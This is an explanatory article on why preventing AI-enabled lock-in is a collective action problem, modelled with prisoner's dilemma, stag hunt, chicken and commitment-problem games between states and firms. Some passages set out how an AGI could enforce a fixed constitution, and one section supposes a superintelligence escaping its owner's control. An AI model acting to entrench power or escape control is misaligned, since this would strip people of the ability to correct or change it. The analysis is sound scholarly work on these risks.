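# Collective action problems in preventing AI-enabled lock-in

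## Lock-in, and why preventing it takes cooperation

In writing about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI), lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some feature of the world, such as who holds power, which institutions govern, or which values powerful people act on. Much of the worry is that advanced AI would let a state, a company or a small group entrench itself, making its power, rules or values hard for others to undo later. Most people would stand to lose from this, but their shared interest in preventing it may not be enough, because each party that holds back depends on the others to hold back too. Economists and philosophers call this kind of difficulty a collective action problem.

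### What counts as lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define lock-in as happening at a certain time if some feature of the world's long-run future is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with only a reduced set of possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability. By probability they mean roughly what an imagined observer would forecast after watching millions of similar civilisations, while still treating things like the weather as random.

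Human extinction counts as lock-in under this definition, and so does a wave of space settlement in many directions if it makes worldwide coordination permanently impossible. They are most concerned about global value lock-in, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a small part of the original range and are very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside it. This would last at least millions of years, though not necessarily forever.

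The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid that wording because it depends on who is supposed to be making the change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of a ruler who could reform society at any moment but never will. He considers this a central case of lock-in, although nothing about the situation is impossible to alter. He adds that the definition has no sharp boundary, since "notable" and "significant" are matters of degree. Lock-in also doesn't require society to stop changing when it happens. Suppose the United States or China became the one dominant power after building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The winner's system of government might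 change many times afterwards, but which of the two had won could still matter enormously for as long as civilisation lasts.

### How an AI could hold a constitution fixed

Many past rulers wanted their order to last. War ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Other regimes changed because rulers died and their successors thought differently, new technologies favoured new values, or soldiers joined or allowed a coup. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could remove most of these sources of change. MacAskill condenses the argument into four steps. He imagines a dominant power, such as a country, company, alliance or world government, that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely.

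1. The dominant power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal. The text can be long and subtle, because the AGI can study at length how the founders would want hard cases decided.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI might run the country outright. Or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI, and watch for anyone trying to build forces without the same loyalty.
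3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that the loss of one copy does not matter.
4. As newer AI systems take over the work and learn on the job, it reloads the original AGI to check that their goals still match the text. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

The third step relies on simple arithmetic. If each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of random damage, independently of the others, the chance that a majority of three copies are damaged is about 3 in 10,000. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000, and it keeps falling exponentially as copies are added. The copies have to be far apart because an earthquake would strike every copy in one building at once.

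The fourth step is less certain, because an AGI that enforces a constitution in a changing world has to keep learning, and learning might shift its goals, as it does with people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting systems to a well-tested state, or waking several fresh copies of the original, briefing each one differently and taking a majority vote. A very cautious institution could also forbid any research or philosophy that raised questions the founders had not considered. Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure about goal drift and about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. They do think lock-in would require only an easier version of alignment, since human-level systems would be good enough and a dominant power could ban more capable but less trustworthy ones. They are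 assessing what would be feasible, and don't forecast that anyone will attempt lock-in.

If lock-in is feasible, the first group to entrench itself might keep the power it takes. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might turn on them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters than from human ones. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Extreme power concentration* that once machines do the economic and military work, people have no labour to withhold and no force to use, so strikes and uprisings lose their power. Opponents who failed to act in time could not count on reversing lock-in later. Even if no single power ruled the world, a country could entrench a regime within its own borders and keep it for as long as the country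 held a stable share of global power. The regime could start with only a few years' security and use that time to extend it.

Holden Karnofsky (2021) notes in *Weak point in "most important century"* that a society that declines to lock anything in can change its mind later, whereas a few years under a society that favours lock-in could settle the matter indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point in terms of probability. If the chance that somebody succeeds is 1% every year, the chance that the future is still open after *n* years is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 37% after one century and less than 1% after five. This assumes that the yearly risk never falls. An agreement might reduce it, but would then have to keep it low for as long as the technology existed.

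### The meadow and the thousand neighbours

80,000 Hours argues that preventing extreme concentrations of power is in the interests of almost everyone, including most of today's powerful people, who might otherwise lose out to their rivals. Prevention might still fail because of a collective action problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines this as a situation in which every member of a group would be better off if all of them did a particular thing than if none did, but conflicts between their perceived interests threaten to leave them all worse off.

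The philosopher David Hume gave the classic example of a collective action problem around 1740. Two neighbours who share a meadow can agree to drain it, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand neighbours are very unlikely to manage it, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

Suppose a day's digging takes effort worth £10, draining the meadow needs both neighbours, and the drained meadow is worth £20 to each. A neighbour who expects the other to dig gains £10 by digging too, and nothing by staying at home. Such gains and losses are called payoffs. Both neighbours digging is an equilibrium, which means that neither can do better by changing only his own choice. Both staying at home is also an equilibrium, because a man who digs alone loses £10 and drains nothing. The outcome therefore depends largely on what each expects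 the other to do.

Now suppose the meadow has a thousand owners, and each person's digging adds £20 to its value, spread evenly over all of them. A digger pays £10 and gets back two pence, whatever the others do. Each owner therefore does best by staying at home, and in the only equilibrium nobody digs and the meadow stays wet. If they had all dug, each would have made a profit of £10.

The drained meadow is a public good for its owners. A public good is, roughly, one that nobody can supply to one member of a group without making it available to the rest. With the purest public goods, such as street lighting or clean air, one person's use also leaves no less for others. Free riding means enjoying such a good without contributing to it.

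A coordination failure is a different problem. The two neighbours might both be willing to dig, but one turns up on Monday and the other on Tuesday. They lack information, which a message would supply. The thousand people may all know when the digging starts and still have reason to stay at home, so their options, payoffs or preferences have to change. Fines for staying at home might work, but somebody then has to pay for the policing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this exchanges one free rider problem for a more tolerable one.

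An open future is much like a public good, because a country that makes sacrifices to keep it open cannot reserve the benefit for itself. One sacrifice is restraint. A country that could entrench itself, or build the means to do so, chooses not to, much as people help limit pollution by holding back. Another is the work of watching for violators and standing up to them. Countries are tempted to leave this work to others, which is the same temptation Hume described.

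Lock-in differs from the neighbours' case in how much damage one defector can do. An idle neighbour among the thousand costs each of the others two pence and saves himself a day's work, whereas a successful entrencher could end the open future for everybody and would gain far more than a day's rest. Preventing lock-in therefore requires either that everyone able to entrench holds back or that the others can stop anyone who doesn't.

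### States, companies and the people a ruler needs

The problem arises at three levels. Between states, each government may fear that a rival will use AI to gain a lasting advantage. Between companies, the first developer to automate AI research might pull far ahead, so each has a reason to hurry. Within a state or company, a would-be ruler depends on soldiers, officials, engineers and citizens, many of whom may oppose a seizure of power but hesitate to be the first to refuse. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country because they persuaded other forces not to intervene.

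If Hume is right about numbers, the first two levels should be easier, since only a few states and companies are near the front of AI development, and a few parties can watch one another. The economist Mancur Olson, who wrote the first book-length study of free riding in 1965, concluded that small, tightly knit groups tend to prevail over large, loosely connected majorities, which is discouraging for the third level, where a small circle faces a whole population. AI might also reduce the number of people whose refusal matters. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. An organisation that could do such work with AI would have far fewer people to win over.

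A problem at one level can create problems at another. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government fears that China will overtake it and puts all American AI development under a secret council. The leading company takes three of the nine seats, supplies the council's AI advisers, and ends up steering its decisions. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. Stronger government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so.

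Whether lock-in is a collective action problem also depends on whose interests one counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that climate change is a collective action problem among nations that persist through time, but not obviously among individuals, because people who are old and rich today will not suffer most of the harm from their own emissions. Lock-in may be similar. Most of the people who would live under a locked-in regime have not been born, so they cannot make agreements with anyone. A ruler's inner circle might benefit from lock-in for their whole lives, in which case they would have no shared interest in preventing it that others could appeal to.

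### Two doubts about the question

Some people think this kind of lock-in will not happen. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change greatly, and software never dies but "consistently rots". He adds that an immortal power would not automatically win control of the world. He thinks MacAskill has to rely on a "foom", a sudden leap in ability by a single AI, to explain such a takeover, and he doubts that there will be one. Hanson's examples count against inferring fixed values from long life alone. They are weaker against the four-step scheme, since no city has been able to restore its founders to their original state and put them in command of the police. The disagreement about takeover is harder to settle. Karnofsky, who takes lock-in seriously,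 agrees that competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. He argues that this competition might still end if one developer gained a great lead, if the major powers divided up space between them, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack. He says he is far from confident in all this.

Others would welcome some lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights as worth making permanent, and suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except those people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Some stability may even be necessary to keep worse values from taking hold. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between values might itself bring about the lock-in it was meant to prevent. 80,000 Hours considers concentrated power a grave danger on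 balance, but sees some advantages in it, since a single AI developer would have no competitors pressing it to skimp on safety, and a world with one dominant country would have no great-power wars.

These views change the payoffs in the collective action problem. MacAskill observes that to someone convinced their own values are right, declining to lock them in can look reckless, since a fascist regime might take over later. Suppose a government values an open future at 60, its own lock-in at 100 and its rival's at 0. If it expects to win a scramble for lock-in half the time, the scramble is worth 50 to it, so it would prefer that both sides hold back. If it puts its chances above 60%, it would rather scramble. Two rivals may each believe they have a 70% chance, although at least one of them must be wrong. Even if both judge the odds to be equal, and so prefer an open future to a scramble,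 each would do better still by locking in its own values while the other held back.

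## Simple games of mutual restraint: prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

Two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma if both prefer an open future to an evenly matched race to lock in their values, but each would gain by locking in its own values while the other held back. Fairly small changes to their payoffs produce two other games, the stag hunt and chicken, in which the prospects for an agreement are different. Which game they are in depends largely on who suffers when one of them races ahead. Most published models of AI races assume that everyone suffers, which fits some dangers better than it fits lock-in.

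### One table, three games

Suppose two blocs of states each choose whether to hold back or entrench, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one bloc's payoffs on an arbitrary scale. The other bloc's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The rival holds back | The rival entrenches |
|---|---|---|
| **The bloc holds back** | R = 3 (mutual restraint) | S = 1 (life under the rival's lock-in) |
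| **The bloc entrenches** | T = 4 (entrenching alone) | P = 2 (a contested race) |

With these numbers the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Entrenching brings a bloc 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival entrenches. Each bloc therefore does better by entrenching whatever the other does, so both entrench and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because a bloc that fully believed its rival's promise would still gain by entrenching.

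If T falls to 2.5, perhaps because seizing control would be dangerous even without opposition, each bloc prefers to hold back when it is sure its rival will, but still prefers to entrench when it expects its rival to. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria, as digging and staying at home were for Hume's two neighbours. If the rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) and entrenching is worth 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so holding back is better only when *q* is above two thirds. A bloc that prefers an open future to any other outcome might therefore still entrench because it is only 60% sure that its rival will hold back.

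Mutual restraint is harder with more participants. If one entrencher is enough to end the open future, each bloc has to trust all the others. If each of the others is independently 90% likely to hold back, the probability that they all do is 73% with three others and 66% with four, which is just below the threshold.

In chicken, T is 4 again and P is 0, so a contested race, which might mean nuclear war, is worse than living under the rival's lock-in. Each bloc now wants to entrench if the other will yield, and to yield if the other will entrench. In two of the equilibria, one bloc rules and the other submits. In a third, each entrenches with probability one half, so they clash in a quarter of cases. Fear of war here helps whichever bloc can convince the other that it will not turn back, rather than protecting an open future.

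*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. An attempt at lock-in could involve all three, so the payoffs need closer study.

### Why repetition may not help

Players who meet again and again can often escape the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each bloc holds back for as long as the other does, but entrenches for ever after any breach, a strategy known as a grim trigger. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a bloc gives to the next round compared with the present one. Restraint brings R in every round. A breach brings T once and P from then on, which averages (1 − δ)T + δP per round. Restraint is at least as good when

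δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

which is one half with the numbers in the table. The rounds must have no known end. If both blocs know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by breaching in it, so neither has a reason to behave well in the round before, and the argument runs back to the start.

This solution assumes that the victim of a breach can still retaliate. A bloc that entrenches successfully gets 4 in every later round too, compared with 3 for restraint, so it gains by entrenching however much it cares about the future.

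Real attempts at entrenchment might fail. Suppose an attempt becomes permanent with probability *w* and otherwise leads to an endless contested race. Each later round is then worth an average of 4*w* + 2(1 − *w*) to the bloc that made the attempt. Even a bloc that gives the distant future almost full weight will hold back only if *w* is below one half, and with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 the limit falls to about 44%. Retaliation can therefore deter entrenchment, provided the other blocs notice an attempt and can respond before it is complete.

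### Races with a shared disaster

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. As described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of zero. Each team has a reason to cut safety, which pushes the others to cut theirs. *Racing to the precipice* found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. Surprisingly, the risk also rose when teams knew more about each other. This isn't an argument against inspections in general, because knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing that it is keeping an agreement.

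*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, reduces the problem to four quantities. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or war between great powers.

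Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, so the head start is worth (0.5 − *x*)(A − B). If this is more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is what Abraham and her colleagues call a coordination game, with the same structure as the stag hunt. If A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.25, for example, the head start is worth 2. With *c* = 1, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, and both countries accelerate. With *c* = 3, they are 5, 6, 3 and 1, and mutual caution becomes an equilibrium. A country then does better by being cautious if the probability that its rival will be cautious exceeds the value of the head start divided by *c*. This threshold is two thirds when *c* is 3 and 20% when *c* is 10.

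Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI. In their model, however, *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, an assumption they suggest relaxing. If a second country's acceleration added more danger than its head start was worth, a country might accelerate when its rival held back and hold back when its rival accelerated, as in chicken.

The race can also be modeled as a repeated game. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect the benefits of ordinary progress and play another round. The game ends when AGI arrives. Under a grim trigger strategy, each country is cautious until the other races, and then races in every later round. This can still keep both countries cautious if *p* is high enough and ordinary progress benefits them more when both are cautious than when both race, because a country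 that cheats gains from its head start only if AGI arrives before the other reacts.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the case for racing and try to turn it against itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. On those assumptions, they argue, a racing state faces three dangers:

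- Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before completion.
- A system able to overwhelm the great powers' armed forces could also overwhelm its owner if it escaped control. The sudden leap in ability needed to outrun every rival would leave little time to develop methods of control.
- The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as the state had over other states, which would make a coup far more likely.

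They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. On the only reading of their payoff table that fits their text, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. Restraint is the better choice whenever the chance that the other side will hold back exceeds one in nine, and they infer that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. These numbers are only illustrative, and another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. In that example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that China will build it with a probability of 20% if America doesn't. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build it. They would have to be more than 90% sure that China would hold back before doing so themselves.

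Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, calculate such thresholds for countries of unequal strength. Each country either pauses to make its system as safe as possible or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both countries *C*, which can be much larger than 1. If the rival pauses, a country does best to pause as well when

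*C* ≥ (*W* / *r*) × (1 − e^(−*b*)) × *L* − 1.

Here *r* is the risk from racing, *b* measures the speed gained by racing, and *L* is the country's chance of losing if both choose the same policy. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1), with little uncertainty about how capability turns into victory (*b* = 1.5), the threshold is about 1.6. A similar formula for pausing against a rival that races gives a threshold of about 8.9. These thresholds separate three of the paper's four "worlds". If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries race (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt (Trust). Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony).

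The fourth world, Subversion, requires a gap between the countries. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy, and *C* is 2. The leader pauses even if its rival races, since it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely. The laggard races, because racing is its best chance of overtaking a careful leader. A large lead can therefore make the leader more cautious and the laggard less cautious, even before anyone considers how the lead might change over time.

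### Can a shared disaster deter anyone?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared disaster does not deter countries from deploying AGI once a winner-takes-all race is under way. In a simplified version of the argument, two countries compete for a prize of 100, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster that does damage of *D* to each, whichever deploys first. Deploying first is worth 90 − 0.1*D*, and waiting while the rival deploys is worth −0.1*D*. The difference is 90 however large *D* is, so a rational country deploys even when it expects a net loss. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region" and shows that this region grows as the disaster gets worse.

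This contradicts the RAND model less than it seems to. In that model too, *c* affects a country's choice only if the rival might be cautious. If the rival is sure to accelerate, the country incurs *c* either way. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as the default, whereas Abraham and her colleagues study countries that can still choose before the race begins, so much of the disagreement is about whether it is too late to make that choice. In the model by Roussel and his co-authors, it can make sense for a country to pause even if its rival is racing, because the risk depends on how careful the winner was. A cautious country might still win and so prevent the disaster.

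Tan proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the damage, or sharing the prize. Liability works because it falls only on the player who deploys, and so does not cancel out. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race, the risk likewise falls only on developers who ignore safety precautions. In lock-in, by contrast, the player who defects may be the only one who benefits.

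### Competing firms

Firms may be in any of these games, depending on how much they gain by releasing early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product at once or test it first. If a product turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the damage. If a product released early turns out to be safe, the firm keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

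In the simplest version, testing reveals every fault, so the firms learn nothing extra from early release and would jointly do best to wait. Suppose each product is 55% likely to be unsafe, liability for an unsafe product equals the profit from a safe one, the products' risks have a correlation of 0.5, and both periods count equally. A firm that releases early alone then has an expected first-period loss of 0.1. If it would keep 90% of the market later, the gain from pre-empting its rival is about 0.13, and both firms release early whatever each expects the other to do. If it would keep 70%, the gain is about 0.065, and early release is worthwhile only if the rival also releases early, because the two firms then split the market and the loss. Choi and his co-authors call this a race driven by the fear of missing out, and both firms would be better off in the other equilibrium, where they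 wait. If it would keep 60%, the gain is about 0.03 and neither firm releases early.

When testing is less reliable and the products share the same flaws, there can also be equilibria in which only one firm releases early and the other waits. As in chicken, the firms do opposite things, but here the firm that waits learns from the other's release.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, expressed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium but a lasting agreement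 to keep pace with safety is not. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. Between these two limits, either can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines firms that can stop for good but suspect that their rival never will. When the firms have little trust in their rival's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

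### When only the loser suffers

Loss of control of a superintelligence would hurt the country that built it along with everyone else. A country that locks in its own values gets what it wants, so the harm falls mainly on those who wanted something else. Adding a harm of 1.5 to the original prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference. If the harm is shared, it reduces both blocs' payoffs by 1.5 whenever either bloc entrenches. If only the loser suffers, it reduces S by 1.5 and P by 0.75, because each bloc has an even chance of losing a contested race.

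| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added harm | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Harm of 1.5 to both blocs | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Stag hunt |
| Harm of 1.5 to the loser only | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Increasing the shared harm makes restraint easier. When that harm is 1.5, each bloc must be two-thirds sure that the other will hold back, but when it is 5, each need only be 20% sure. Increasing the one-sided harm never changes the game. A bloc that entrenches alone doesn't suffer this harm, so T stays at 4, while the outcome for a bloc that holds back alone gets worse. Both blocs have more to gain from an agreement as the harm grows, but in a single round each still has a reason to break it.

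The hopeful results of the RAND and Roussel models don't hold under this change. In the RAND example with *c* = 3, suppose the cost of 3 falls only on the country that comes second. The value of a head start then rises from 2 to 2.75 and no shared cost offsets it, so accelerating is always the better choice. A larger winner's advantage also favors accelerating in the Roussel model. Raising *W* from 0.7 to 1 doubles the threshold for a stable pause between equals, from about 0.8 to 1.6.

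Both models also leave out the open future. Somebody always wins, even when both countries are cautious, so restraint only makes the race safer. If the shared cost is zero, two cautious countries in the RAND model do no better than two reckless ones. Such models need an outcome in which nobody wins, like R in the table, before we can learn much from them about preventing lock-in.

The findings about temptation apply easily to lock-in. Enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model and the early firm's market share in Choi and colleagues' model both widen the gap between winning and losing, as lock-in would. The restraint of the firms in Choi and colleagues' model is harder to apply, because it depends on private liability and on their ability to withdraw a bad product.

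The threat of retaliation can also sustain restraint, as long as no attempt is decisive at once. With the one-sided harm in the table, a contested race is worth 1.25 instead of 2, so the threat of one is a stronger deterrent. Blocs now need to give the future a weight of only 0.36, instead of 0.5, to hold back. A very patient bloc will hold back unless its attempt has more than a 64% chance of lasting success, up from 50%. Fudenberg and Koh prove a more general result. If the risk of disaster is below a certain ceiling, the threat of an endless race can make firms keep pace with safety exactly when both prefer that to racing. Their conditions allow for rivals who hurt each other more than they help themselves, so the result could hold even with a very small risk of disaster. But it applies to a version of their model in which firms see each other's moves immediately and neither can ever finish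 the race.

In the repeated version of the RAND model, whether both countries stay cautious depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. Suppose the head start stays at 2.75, there is no shared cost, and ordinary progress gives each country 3 per round if both are cautious and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4. A grim trigger then keeps both cautious if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 50%.

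Some of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe remain even when the AI is perfectly controlled. A rival might attack a project before it is finished, which would lower T and could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the only threat is a ruinous war once both sides are racing, it lowers P instead and may produce chicken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A government that expects T may therefore get P.

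Lock-in by a state could harm most of its own people because of the danger of a coup. For them T might be 2.5, while for the small group in charge of the AI it is still 4. The same country could be in a stag hunt if its legislature decides and in a prisoner's dilemma if the small group does. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs hide this difference because they treat each state as a single player.

The risk of losing control of AI would also discourage attempts at lock-in, but only while control is in doubt, because a would-be ruler gains nothing from an AI that doesn't obey. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government institutes since 2023 as signs that states take this risk more seriously, and think a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Progress in controlling AI would weaken this reason for rivals to hold back while making lock-in more feasible. In Roussel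 and colleagues' model, if better methods cut the risk of racing from 15% to 5% without slowing the race, the threshold for a stable pause between equals would rise from about 1.6 to 6.8.

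## Why a leading power's promise of restraint is hard to believe

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt treat rivals' strength as fixed, but in AI development one state may pull ahead while the others see it happening. Suppose the leader sincerely wants an open future and promises never to impose its will on anyone. The others may believe the leader is sincere today but still not rely on its promise, because it will later be strong enough to break the promise and gain from doing so. This is a commitment problem, and it gives weaker states a reason to act while they still can.

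### War between states that understand each other

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states in a dispute can normally find some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one. They may misjudge each other, since each side has reasons to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans. Even if they understand each other perfectly, they may still fight because neither can trust the other to keep the bargain.

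Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than fight face to face. Without a sheriff they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and repeated encounters don't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate. The temptation to attack depends on the value of surprise. If a state would win 90% of the wars it started but only 10% of those the other side started, peace could hold only if the two sides' combined costs of war were at least 80% of the value of what was in dispute. Fearon doubts that real states often reach this extreme. Even the leaders of July 1914, who put great faith in striking first, had until then lived in peace with the same weapons.

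He thinks fear of decline is the more common danger. In his model, two states divide something of value, such as influence over a region, in every period. It is worth 1 per period, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it for good. One state's chance of winning a war falls from *p*₁ now to *p*₂ from the next period on. As before, δ is the weight this declining state gives to the next period, and *c* is its cost of war, spread evenly over all periods.

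Fighting now is worth *p*₁ − *c* per period on average. If the declining state waits, the most its rival can do for it is to hand over everything in the first period. After that the rival is stronger, and will concede only enough to make war not worth fighting, which is *p*₂ − *c*. The first period has a weight of 1 − δ in the average and all later periods together have a weight of δ, so waiting is worth at most (1 − δ) + δ(*p*₂ − *c*). The declining state therefore attacks if

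*p*₁ − *c* > (1 − δ) + δ(*p*₂ − *c*),

which simplifies to

*p*₁ − δ*p*₂ > (1 − δ)(1 + *c*).

Fearon writes the condition with the rising state's chances and the total cost of the war, but it is the same inequality.

Suppose the declining state's chances fall from 50% to 5% and δ is 0.95. The left side is then 0.4525. If *c* is 0.1, the right side is 0.055 and the state attacks. If *c* is 9, meaning war costs nine times the value of everything in dispute, the right side is 0.5 and the state doesn't attack.

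The declining state attacks unless *c* is above about 8, which looks far too high, since few people would accept losses eight times the value of what they were fighting for. The threshold is this high because once *c* is larger than *p*₂, the later concession *p*₂ − *c* is negative, meaning terms that leave the loser worse off than with nothing. Fearon's model rules out such terms, because the rising state can't demand more than the whole stake. With that limit, waiting is worth 0.05 in this example, and the declining state attacks only if *c* is below 0.45. Each threshold is correct under its own assumption, and the difference matters for lock-in. A state that expects only to lose all its influence will put up with a good deal to avoid a costly war, but one that expects permanent subjugation might fight a war that costs far more than it could ever win.

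According to Fearon, the declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later. It need not expect an attack, and nobody in the model is greedy or mistaken. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have been tempted to do so anyway. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself. The same distrust can block small concessions. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more.

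Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, first strikes, disputes over strategic territory, and some coups and civil wars. A side that is temporarily strong can use force to secure a share of the benefits. To prevent this, its rival would have to promise it future benefits, but the rival will want to break that promise once it becomes stronger. Bargaining fails when the shift in power in a single period is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

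Peace is a little easier to sustain in Powell's model of preventive war than in Fearon's, because the declining state makes the offers and so keeps what is saved by avoiding war. If both states care greatly about the future, the declining one attacks when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the fall in its chances of winning and *d* is the share of the stake that war destroys. Facing a fall of 45 percentage points, it attacks if war would destroy less than about 31% of the stake. A compounding lead in AI could produce an unusually large and rapid shift in power. A rising state can sometimes prevent war by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, and proposals to share the resources that AI brings are based on this idea.

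### Paying to be believed

A leader that won't give up its strength might try to prove its good intentions in other ways. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival as states. Patell and Guest mainly want to avert a preventive attack on the United States. They use "restraint" more narrowly than most writers on lock-in, to mean acquiring overwhelming power and then declining to use it.

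A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. It makes a leading power's promise of restraint hard to believe for two reasons, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem and the type shift problem. The power shift problem is that a signal of restraint has to be evidence of how the leader will behave when it is far stronger, but a sum of money that would hurt to lose today might be trivial after an AI-driven boom. The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change, either because new people take office or because the same people grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

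Governments usually try to make their promises credible by attaching a cost to them. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by using its advantage. The table shows how different kinds of cost would affect its choice once it had that advantage.

| Cost attached to the promise | Payoff from using the advantage | Payoff from holding back | Gain from breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
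| 40, paid whatever the leader does | 60 | −40 | 100 |
| 40, paid only if it breaks the promise | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 120, paid only if it breaks the promise | −20 | 0 | −20 |

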